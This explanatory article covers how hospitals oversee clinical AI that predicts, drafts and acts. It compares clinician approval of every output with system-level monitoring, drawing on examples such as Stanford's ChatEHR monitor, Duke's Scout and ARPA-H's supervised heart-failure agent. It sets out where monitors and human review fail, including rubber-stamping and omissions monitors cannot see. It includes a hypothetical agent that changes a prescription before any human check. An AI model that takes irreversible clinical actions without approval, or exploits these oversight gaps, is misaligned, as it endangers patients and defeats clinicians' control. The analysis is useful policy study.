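# Oversight of AI that drafts and acts in healthcare

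## What changes when clinical software writes or acts

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support patient care or carry out parts of it. Oversight of clinical AI is how people check what the software produces, correct it, and answer for the harm when it goes wrong. For a long time the software mostly gave clinicians a number or a warning, such as that a patient might have sepsis or a scan might show a bleed. Hospitals have since adopted generative AI, which composes new text, and clinicians use it to write visit notes, summarise charts and answer patients' messages. In a few places, software also carries out a step of care itself, such as renewing a prescription.

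A *predictive tool* returns a score, label or alert from a fixed set of possible outputs. A *drafting tool* writes free text for a clinician to approve. An *agent* plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as the health record or an ordering system. People disagree about how to oversee drafting tools and agents. Some think a clinician must approve every output, some think hospitals should monitor the system as a whole, and some think AI should be given autonomy through tests and supervised stages. All of them bring habits formed with predictive tools.

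### How hospitals oversee a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a model that gives every emergency and hospitalised patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. When a score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who looks at the patient and decides what to do. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

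The sepsis tool outputs one number, and the patient later turns out to have sepsis or not, so anyone with the data can check the tool's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases. Across the sites, specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, and between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, which is a good reason for each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

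That is a lot of false alarms, and the ratio of false to true alerts looks worse when every score is counted instead of every hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 study of the same model, reported roughly 24 false alerts for each true one at a threshold of 25. But the hospital knows the ratio and can raise the threshold or silence repeat alerts.

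The known answer is less reliable than it looks. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis when organ dysfunction coincided with an order for cultures and a course of antibiotics, so their count leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated. An alert can also prompt the orders that define a case. Even so, a hospital can apply the same definition to every patient over time and watch for *drift*, a change in performance after deployment caused by new patients, new uses or an updated model. According to the trade outlet Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024 and 79% evaluated or monitored it after deployment, but ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office behind those figures, found that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

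### One heart failure patient, three systems

This example uses an invented but ordinary patient, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure who has just left hospital. Her heart pumps poorly, and fluid collects in her lungs and legs. Every morning she takes 40 mg of furosemide, a diuretic, which makes her kidneys shed salt and water. If she takes too little, the fluid comes back, and if she takes too much, she becomes dehydrated, her potassium falls and her kidneys suffer. She has also been buying ibuprofen for a bad knee, but her record does not mention the drug. Ibuprofen makes the body retain fluid and can injure the kidneys, particularly alongside a diuretic.

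**Predicting.** On the day a patient goes home, a model estimates her chance of readmission within 30 days at 31%. The hospital's threshold is 25%, so her name goes on a list and a nurse phones her. The nurse has only that number to check, and a day or two to compare it with what the patient says on the phone. A month later, the hospital's analysts can also check the model by counting how many patients were readmitted, without having met them. Any change to the patient's care still requires a person's decision. If the score is wrong, someone makes a needless call or fails to make a useful one.

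**Drafting.** A week later she sees her cardiologist for fifteen minutes. An *ambient scribe*, a tool that records the conversation and turns it into a structured note, has a draft ready almost as soon as she stands up. The draft leaves out the ibuprofen, which she mentioned while putting on her coat. To check the draft, the cardiologist has to compare a few dozen statements with what the two of them said, relying on memory unless the clinic keeps the recording. A colleague who was not in the room can tell little more than whether the note reads sensibly. The cardiologist has to check it before the next patient or in the evening, when the visit is harder to remember.

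Some errors in AI drafts are obvious. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an October 2026 account of Epic's scribe in a cardiology clinic, the clinicians describe a Dutch draft that turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun", and another that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy. A cardiologist would notice these errors but could easily overlook a draft's failure to mention ibuprofen.

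Two days after the visit, she writes through the patient portal that her ankles are swollen again and asks whether to take an extra water pill. Software drafts the reply. At WashU, the university in St. Louis, and its partner health system BJC, Epic's tool uses the message and relevant parts of the record to produce a draft, which a physician or other care team member edits, sends or discards. That person may never have met her. If they open the record, they can check the draft against it, but the signed note now in it doesn't mention ibuprofen. They also have little time, since about 95% of patient messages there get an answer within half a day.

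**Acting.** Suppose an agent manages the diuretic. It takes her weight each morning from a connected scale. She has gained two kilograms in four days, so it doubles the furosemide to 80 mg, sends the prescription to the pharmacy, messages her, and books a blood test for the following week to check her potassium and kidney function. A reviewer would need to check the dose, whether she was the person on the scale, whether the agent cancelled the old prescription so that she doesn't take both, and whether anyone will read the blood result. A pharmacist or a heart failure nurse could check all of this if the agent stops and waits for them. If it doesn't wait, she may take the larger dose the next morning, and the first check of any kind will be the blood test a week later. By then, the omission from the note will have carried through two more systems, even though both worked as designed.

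Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a similar agent that monitors blood-clotting results for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner. It raises an alert when values leave the target range, but a human has to consent before any dose changes. They contrast older predictive models, which give a person a discrete output to review, with agents, which start a sequence of actions that can run for hours or days.

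### Why the old checks fit badly

Two good cardiologists would write different notes about the same fifteen-minute visit. The main difficulty is that there is no single right answer against which to compute sensitivity. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, says that older models are generally reproducible, while a generative model can give different outputs for the same input. A small change in the wording of a request can also change the response. Nobody can test every input in advance, and existing quantitative methods may give an incomplete picture.

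Researchers have tried scoring drafts by how many words they share with a reference note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (May 2026) points out that this gives a total for the whole note without showing what changed. "Takes ibuprofen for knee pain" and "denies ibuprofen for knee pain" would be scored as nearly identical. Alternatively, people can check the draft against the recording and count *fabrications* (content that the source does not support) and *omissions* (clinically important content that the draft leaves out). Error rates in these studies vary a good deal with the product, the year and the definition of an error.

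Omissions are harder to oversee than fabrications. A careful reader may well notice a fabrication because it is on the page, as in the FDA paper's example of a visit summary that contains a diagnosis nobody raised. To find an omission, the reader has to go back to the source, which drafting tools are largely meant to make unnecessary. The problem is even worse with chart summaries, since doctors often read them precisely because they don't have time to read the chart.

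Software that drafts also changes the clinician's job. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert goes to the bedside and forms an opinion, but one who gets a draft has to look for reasons to object to an opinion already written in fluent prose. *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers’ emotional wellbeing*, a June 2026 review, describes work shifting from typing to correcting, restructuring and watching for omissions. Clinicians frequently edit the drafts, and *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (April 2026) notes that the amount varies by note section, specialty and person. An edit is evidence that somebody read the draft, but weaker evidence that the draft is now right, because proofreaders are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors.

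Checking what the software writes also takes staff time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (November 2026) summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, in which those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees sixteen patients in that time, one extra minute of checking per note would use up the whole saving. Emory Healthcare's clinical staff handle about 16,500 messages a day, of which some 8,000 are patients' requests for medical advice, according to conference slides by Snider (2026). If software drafted a reply to each request and a reviewer spent two minutes on each draft, the reviewing would fill 33 eight-hour shifts a day. Clinicians open Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025, according to Fierce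 Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. No hospital has the staff to check summaries against charts at that rate, but a hospital could have clinicians check a selection (*sampled review*) or run software that checks the outputs and flags the suspect ones (an *automated monitor*).

Actions also raise a problem of timing, because some can't be undone. A bad draft does no harm if someone fixes it before signing, but nobody can take back a tablet the patient has swallowed. The line between drafting and acting is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. TechTarget reported that Epic's charting tool drafts the note and queues orders. A queued order is formally a draft because it awaits a signature. But if the doctor signs the note and the orders together out of habit, with one click, the effect on the patient would be the same as if the software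 had placed the orders itself.

### What hospitals use in late 2026

Drafting tools are now common in US hospitals. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2024. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% used it a year later, while roughly two-thirds used predictive AI. Their survey covered 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025.

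| Use of AI | Kind of tool | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | Predictive | 70% |
| Flagging high-risk outpatients | Predictive | 59% |
| Helping to interpret images | Predictive | 55% |
| Ambient documentation of visits | Drafting | 73% |
| Writing patient-portal messages | Drafting | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries | Drafting | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handoff | Drafting | 33% |
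| Chatbot for patients | Generative, talks to patients directly | 32% |

These figures are more than a year old and probably low by now. They also count a hospital as a user even if only one of its clinics has the tool. Among hospitals on Epic's record system, three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up over 80% of ambient scribe installations in June 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Epic has since launched its own scribe and told its users' meeting that clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using it by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

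Agents are at an earlier stage. Agent Factory, Epic's platform for building them, is due for wide release in 2027, and one early adopter, ECU Health, has built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients. In October, Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' software. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is putting a voice agent on the line at all eight of its sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures relief for the nurses but doesn't show how the callers who did not reach a nurse directly fared. Research on clinical agents is also thin. A November review by Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept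 work, with few prospective evaluations in routine care.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Hospitals and vendors usually answer concerns about software that writes or acts with the phrase "human in the loop". Strictly, this means the software cannot proceed until a person approves. This is *per-output review*, in which a clinician checks each draft or proposed action before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the software proceeds while a person watches and can step in. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody watches in real time, though someone may audit the results afterwards.

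With a human in the loop, a nurse approves the 80 mg for the woman with heart failure before the prescription is sent. With a human on the loop, the prescription goes out at once, and the nurse sees it on a screen and has perhaps an hour or two to cancel it. With a human out of the loop, a pharmacist reviews one in twenty dose changes at the end of the month. People use "human in the loop" for more than one of these arrangements, so readers can learn little from the phrase alone about whether anyone could have stopped the dose. The FDA paper includes more precise questions about a device's level of autonomy and about whether and how it involves a person. Much in device law also depends on whether a clinician can review what the software recommends.

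Two further terms describe arrangements between full approval and none. An *intervention point* is a defined step at which a person or a rule can stop, change or take over what the system is doing. *Escalation* means that the system hands a case to a human when the case meets a set condition or the system's confidence is low. Epic's assistant for patients, for example, can transfer someone to a live chat with staff. A cautious designer might let the diuretic agent raise the dose once on its own, require a nurse's approval for a second increase, and have the agent send the case to the nurse immediately if the potassium comes back low. None of these rules would have caught the ibuprofen before the first larger dose, because that required someone to ask the patient what else she was taking or notice that the note had left it out.

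## The view that a clinician must approve every output

On this view, nothing that an AI system writes or proposes should take effect until a clinician has looked at the case and agreed. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical software into five levels of autonomy, from A0 to A4. At A2, "human-confirmed execution", the software can prepare an order, but a person has to give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the order goes out. A click by somebody who hasn't looked at the case is not informed authorisation. At A3, "bounded delegated action", the software can carry out the order without anyone approving that case at the time. People who insist on per-output review want clinical AI to stop at A2.

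The fullest recent statement of the case is a letter of 30 July 2026 from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, and ten co-signatories, including the union AFT, the National Association of Social Workers and Physicians for a National Health Program. They asked the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state boards that license and discipline US doctors, to press those boards to oppose prescription-renewing AI systems until someone has reviewed whether they are legal and safe. The FSMB had adopted an AI policy in 2024, and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of doctors, has taken several positions on AI. All these groups want a doctor to stay responsible for care, but the AMA and the FSMB have lately become less clear about whether that requires the doctor to approve every output.

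### Why a clinician has to look

The argument starts from the licence. "No software application holds a medical license," Public Citizen and its co-signatories write, and no AI system takes on a professional's ethical duties. A licence gives the public some power over the person who holds it, even though it doesn't make anyone better at choosing a dose. A board can investigate a doctor and take the licence away. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) explains that boards regulate the doctors who use a tool, not the tool itself. If software renews a prescription without a doctor, the board has nobody to discipline. The FSMB seems to have anticipated this, because it advised boards to examine how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, so that they could go on overseeing whoever provides care, "human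 or otherwise".

The FSMB interprets the duties that come with a medical licence broadly. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from a recommendation should write down why. The FSMB treats "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" as a breach of professional duty, and "any output" includes routine visit notes as well as diagnoses. Doctors also remain responsible for checking that AI-written records are accurate. Inadequate records were the basis of 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common.

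These duties apply to doctors who use AI, but they don't mean that every task needs a doctor. A legislature could make someone else responsible, for example by licensing the company that runs the software. So people who want a clinician to review every output also have to show that the review is useful.

Public Citizen and its co-signatories make that case with prescription renewals, which many people regard as clerical work. They argue that a renewal often calls for judgment about whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue, whether side effects have appeared, and whether a newer drug interacts with the old one. Suppose the woman with heart failure from the previous section asks for more furosemide some months later. The drug and dose are the same and nothing in her record is a reason to refuse, but she is asking ten days early. Her request may be the only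 thing that prompts anyone in the clinic to think about her that month. A nurse who sees it might wonder whether she has been taking extra tablets because her ankles are swelling again, and phone her.

Software can detect some of this too. Rules for an early request or an overdue potassium test are easy to write, and a good renewal system would presumably have them. The argument is stronger when the important fact isn't in the record. The woman's ibuprofen isn't in her notes, so a system that relies on them won't flag the interaction. A nurse who knows her may remember her bad knee and ask what she takes for it. The nurse may also know that her husband, who used to sort her tablets, recently died, or that she tends to say she is fine when she isn't.

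How much this adds depends on who does the reviewing. A clinician who has met the patient, or will call them, has information that the software lacks. A clinician in a central pool who clears a queue of strangers' requests has the same record as the software and less time to read it. The argument therefore supports review by the patient's own team much better than review by anyone with a licence. It is also weaker if the software can question patients itself, since a chatbot can ask about painkillers too. The AMA would probably answer that patients tell people things they don't tell machines. The framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 lists human connection among the physician's enduring responsibilities, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The claim that patients tell people more seems plausible for some patients and some subjects,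 but it is empirical and may well be false for embarrassing subjects.

Finally, when something goes wrong, an investigation can start with the named approver, who can explain what they saw and why they agreed. Public Citizen and its co-signatories point out that harmed patients may struggle to learn who was responsible and to get the records, and that some AI vendors reserve broad protections for themselves in their contracts. The signatories want prescribing, diagnosis and treatment recommendations to stay "attributable to a licensed clinician who meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". They also want the system to record the information it relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

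A traceable decision is easier to investigate, but the person whose name is on it may not be at fault. If a vendor's update makes the software miss drug interactions, the nurse who approved the renewal is simply the easiest person to find. The AMA appears to recognize this danger. Its October 2026 liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and challenges vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who pays when someone sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Malpractice law does not yet divide responsibility as clearly.

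### The AMA's opening for agents

In public the AMA sounds as strict as Public Citizen. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." The AMA has also adopted a policy that AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing or care management must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 went further, calling for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains that in November the association settled on a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA speaks for doctors, whose work these rules protect, which is a reason to judge its arguments on their merits and give little weight to who is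 making them.

The AMA's October 2026 framework for agentic AI takes a different approach. It consists of a principle and four questions. The questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The principle is that agents performing clinical functions need supporting evidence and must keep performing well. Bruce (2026) put the same idea in the headline *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

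That principle is hard to reconcile with strict per-output review. If a nurse has to approve everything an agent does, the agent can't gain clinical authority, however good its record. Under strict review, a nurse would approve the ten-thousandth dose change by the agent that adjusts diuretics just as she approved its first. Under the AMA's principle, a hospital could let the agent change doses alone for patients with healthy kidneys if it had shown that, in those patients, the agent's changes led to low potassium no more often than nurses' changes did. A nurse would still approve changes for patients with kidney disease. In Liu and Liu's terms, the agent would have moved from A2 to A3 for one task in one group of patients. It would lose that permission if its results later got worse, since the AMA wants good performance to be sustained.

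This doesn't contradict the November policy on licences. A doctor or hospital can delegate a task to an agent and stay answerable for it, much as a doctor does with a trainee, without anyone treating the agent as a physician. But the AMA's "in the loop" then can't always mean approving each case. How far the AMA has moved depends on the evidence it would accept. Agents would stay at A2 for years if it required large randomised trials for every task, but could move beyond A2 almost at once if it accepted a vendor's simulation study. Public Citizen and its co-signatories complain that the evidence offered for renewal systems so far has been of the weaker kind, consisting of simulations, company-authored preprints and comparisons in settings unlike those where the tools now run.

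The FSMB may be moving the same way. Its 2024 policy treats AI as a tool in a doctor's hands. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) focuses instead on AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". The workgroup's job was to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the state boards, at a time when several states were proposing regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules. Landi (2026) reported in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that in December the FSMB called for tighter oversight of AI tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions, and for holding them to doctor-level standards. The recommendations would have no force unless state boards adopted them. Holding an autonomous tool to a doctor's standard could be very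 demanding, but it is different from requiring a doctor to approve everything the tool does.

Liu and Liu give the stricter view some support. In their scheme, greater autonomy is optional. Even if an agent performs well, a hospital may reasonably leave a task at A2, or at A1, where the software only advises.

### What twenty insiders reported

Clinician review of each output was also nearly universal in practice, at least until the end of 2025. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, February 2026), a Stanford-led study, draws on 45- to 60-minute interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, install or use healthcare AI. Between August and December 2025, the researchers asked interviewees what "agentic" meant, how far current systems act alone and what would make people trust those systems. They then coded about 173,000 words of transcript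 for recurring themes.

Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight. One doctoral researcher in clinical AI called them "0% autonomous". A fellow in AI ethics and policy knew of none that would make a clinical judgment on its own. One system helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators and cuts the work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, but a clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The participants thought agents worked best on documentation and administrative jobs such as billing and insurers' prior authorisation, and they wanted human oversight there too. The head of one start-up warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records, there would be "terrible mistakes" at a large enough scale.

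Their reasons were partly technical. A professor of medicine described asking a multi-agent system which clinical trials a given patient was eligible for, and getting four trials on some runs and none on others. The professor also thought the field didn't yet know which metrics mattered. Without agreed metrics, developers fall back on doctors' opinions. The start-up head's company has a small group of physicians test each change before release. Such a company relies on human judgment both to test the product and to catch its errors, which, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note, limits how far the product can scale.

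Other reasons were about blame. A biomedical engineering professor said that surgeons may distrust a tool because "at the end of the day, they are on the hook". The start-up head thought society had no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate where the stakes are high.

The study is good evidence of what people in the field believed in late 2025, but weaker evidence of what happened in clinics, because the researchers didn't observe any clinical work. Most participants came from academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and the researchers acknowledge that frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI were underrepresented. The finding is also becoming dated. By July 2026, Public Citizen and its co-signatories were objecting to pilots, including Utah's, in which doctors review an initial set of cases and the software later acts on its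 own.

The study also doesn't show that the oversight works, since nobody counted the errors that reviewers caught or missed. The participants' reasons for oversight matter because a hospital that has a doctor approve the output because the software is unreliable needs the doctor to read it, while a hospital that mainly wants someone to be answerable needs only a signature, which the doctor can give without reading anything.

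### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to this view is that approval can become a habit. Someone who has approved several hundred sound proposals will probably check the next one less carefully, and experiments on reviewers give some support for this concern. One of the Stanford study's participants, a doctoral student in biomedical data science, thought that verification was "probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". If that is right, faster software mostly adds to the outputs waiting for someone to check them.

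Public Citizen and its co-signatories raise this objection themselves. They warn that professionals often face institutional pressure to approve AI outputs quickly, particularly in busy settings, and that supervision can then become "rubber-stamp approval of machine-generated conclusions". They conclude that hospitals and boards should make oversight "substantive, not symbolic". A reviewer would need protected time, which the clinic reserves for checking. Suppose a pharmacist receives 240 proposed renewals in an eight-hour shift. Checking them takes the whole shift at two minutes each but only forty minutes at ten seconds each, which leaves the rest of the shift for work that the hospital bills for.

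The reviewer also needs to be able to refuse an output in practice. Refusing is harder if a manager counts approvals per hour, or if approving takes one click while refusing takes a phone call and a written explanation. It is harder still if nobody is free to take over the case, because the patient then goes without care.

To distinguish real review from symbolic review, the letter proposes that boards require documentation of when clinicians intervene, override or reject AI output, and not assume that oversight exists because a doctor's name is attached. This would catch the worst cases, such as a reviewer who approves everything within seconds, but would help less with ordinary ones. If one renewal in 500 is unsafe, a perfect reviewer in the pharmacist's position would refuse about one every two shifts. A careless reviewer of a worse system might refuse just as many by catching only the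 obvious errors. Their logs would look the same, so nobody could tell the two reviewers apart without planting known errors in the queue.

Doing all this properly would use up much of the time that the software was meant to save. Public Citizen and its co-signatories accept that and call staff shortages a serious concern, but they hold that pressure for efficiency can't justify weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable answer to a hospital that wants to cut its payroll, but it is harder to defend to a patient whose furosemide runs out while her request waits for a reviewer, because the delay can put her back in hospital too. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and co-authors went further in a JAMA opinion piece that Axios described, arguing that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes as AI overtakes doctors at cognitive tasks. Whyte countered that just performing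 a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, but that doesn't settle whether patients do better with a reviewer.

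## The view that oversight should watch the whole system

Careful review of every output takes a lot of clinicians' time and hurried review may add little, so some people would let most outputs take effect without individual approval. Clinicians would instead study the system's overall behaviour: how often it makes mistakes, with which patients, and whether it has got worse since the last update. Stanford and Duke already monitor generative AI this way, but in addition to reviewing each output. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, wants clinicians to see only some of an AI agent's decisions. Its ADVOCATE programme is funding an agent that treats heart failure and a second AI system to supervise it.

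### Errors that show only in the totals

Emory would need 33 shifts a day to review every drafted reply. With three shifts a day, clinicians could instead spend five minutes on each of nearly 300 drafts, which is long enough to open the record. Slides posted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe the usual human in the loop as a physician "reviewing in 5 seconds, managing 5 other things". This is a speaker's description, not a measurement, but it fits the worry that approval becomes a habit when most outputs are fine.

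Some errors also can't be detected from a single case. Suppose the diuretic agent from the earlier example manages 2,000 patients and raises the dose slightly too often in those with weak kidneys. Each increase is within the guidelines, so a nurse reviewing them one at a time would have no reason to refuse any. The problem appears only when someone counts kidney injuries and finds them in 6% of the agent's patients but 3% of similar patients under nurses' care.

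Duke's health system found a subtler problem by testing one task on a series of patients. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, Duke's software for answering clinicians' questions about a patient's record. In April 2026, clinicians testing its discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke instructed the software to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and later in every Scout answer. This change covered all of Scout's users, whereas correcting a single summary would have protected only one patient. But expert readers found the error, which is a reason to give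 some clinicians time to read closely as part of watching the system.

### From the log to the off switch

**Logging** comes first, because nobody can study outputs that the hospital hasn't kept. Scout logs every task with its response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback, so when a defect emerges Duke can work out which users it may have affected. An agent's log would also need to record its actions, such as whether it cancelled the old furosemide prescription when it sent the new one. Someone besides the people who run a system should be able to vouch for its log. Duke's security reviewers raised this concern about Scout, and Scout's developers now send prompts and responses to a separate index of the health system's logs.

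The next step is **sampled review**, in which clinicians read some outputs chosen at random, to estimate the ordinary error rate, and probably some chosen because the stakes are high. The rarer the error, the more outputs they need to read. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute. Griot found in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that clinicians sent less feedback after a hospital's AI assistant moved from pilot to routine use.

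**Automated monitors** can cover far more outputs than people can. For any saved Scout task that it opens to all eligible users, Duke requires automated fact-checking, checks for consistency between cases, and audits by another language model. Major findings go to the governance committee. By early August 2026, only two of 752 saved tasks had completed the approval process for this wider use. The rest stayed with individuals or small groups, and anyone using a personal task still has to check each output.

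**Thresholds** set the point at which a measurement requires a decision. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who has to act if it changes and what they should do. The hospital uses the results to decide which systems to update, modify or decommission. It helps to settle the plan before launch, because it is easy to put off acting afterwards.

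A threshold also has to distinguish a real decline from a temporary dip. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate statistical tests for whether the incoming data have changed and whether performance has fallen. If a clinic starts seeing older patients, its data will change, but the software may still perform well. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

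Finally, **a named team** needs the authority to switch the system off. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board that includes clinical and IT leaders, and an agreed sequence of pausing, recalibrating and retiring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient-safety non-profit, describes organisations where a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. It also warns that most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. The National Academies slides describe monitoring as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

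Staffing also affects whether a hospital can pause an agent. If an agent adjusts diuretics for 2,000 people and the team pauses it on a Friday night, somebody has to look after those people on Saturday. A hospital that no longer employs the nurses who used to do this work may be unable to pause the agent safely.

### How Stanford monitors its chart assistant

Stanford's ChatEHR, which is in routine use, lets clinicians ask questions of a language model that can read the patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users ran 23,000 sessions.

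The platform also runs seven fixed tasks, such as screening for surgical infections, and Stanford can monitor these much as it would a sepsis alert. Clinicians record the correct answers for a set of real patients, and the team reruns the task on that set whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model.

The chat window is harder to monitor because users can ask it anything. Stanford logs each session, and software sorts the questions by task. Summaries are the most common request, so the team took a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025 and ran an automated monitor on the 719 summaries in it. The monitor split each summary into single factual claims and checked each one against the patient's record. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were missing from the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had one such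 claim or none, so a minority must have had many. ChatEHR picks a model for each request based on the request's length, so these averages describe the late-2025 set-up rather than any one model.

User feedback would have given a more favorable picture, since only about 5% of users gave any and two-thirds of it was positive. The team read errors from the July 2025 pilot by hand and found recurring types, including events in the wrong order, confused lab values and actions credited to the wrong person. A doctor who noticed one wrong date could not have known that dates were a general weakness.

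Stanford's leaders saw the pilot results, with 2.49 unsupported claims per summary, and approved the wider launch. That may well have been right, since users are trained to verify outputs before relying on them for decisions. But because users are supposed to make that check, Stanford's experience can't show whether monitoring would be enough without it. The monitor also could only check claims that a summary made, so a summary that left out a patient's kidney disease could have scored perfectly.

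### The ADVOCATE programme

ADVOCATE is the most complete design for a system that mostly does without individual checks. ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. The programme aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that looks after people with heart failure between visits, at any hour. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited proposals, says a clinician would prescribe the agent. It would then talk to the patient, read data from the record and from wearable devices, and start or change some heart medicines on its own.

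Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each building a version of the agent. Stanford University is building the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the results in their own and partner health systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them from outside. The solicitation sets out a 39-month schedule:

| Months from the start | What is due |
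|---|---|
| 6 | First prototypes, ready for early testing with patients and clinicians |
| 9 to 12 | Outside evaluation on synthetic patients, after which ARPA-H may drop teams |
| 21 to 24 | Second outside evaluation, comparing the agents with cardiologists |
| 24 to 39 | Trials that assign patients at random to the agent or to usual care |

The agent and the supervisor would take different routes through the FDA. The agent is a medical device, and its developers must submit it for authorisation within 24 months. According to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), Atman plans to apply at month 12 for permission to study its version in patients, and then to use the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status for methods that companies can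 use to evaluate their devices. Other developers could then use the same supervisor for agents that treat other diseases. The status seems poorly suited to software that will also block prescriptions in real time, and the FDA may require more than that qualification.

ARPA-H says in its solicitation that the overarching goal for the supervisor is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve outputs before anything happens to the patient. Health systems must still require a clinician's agreement in high-risk situations. But that didn't satisfy John Whyte of the AMA, who said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety".

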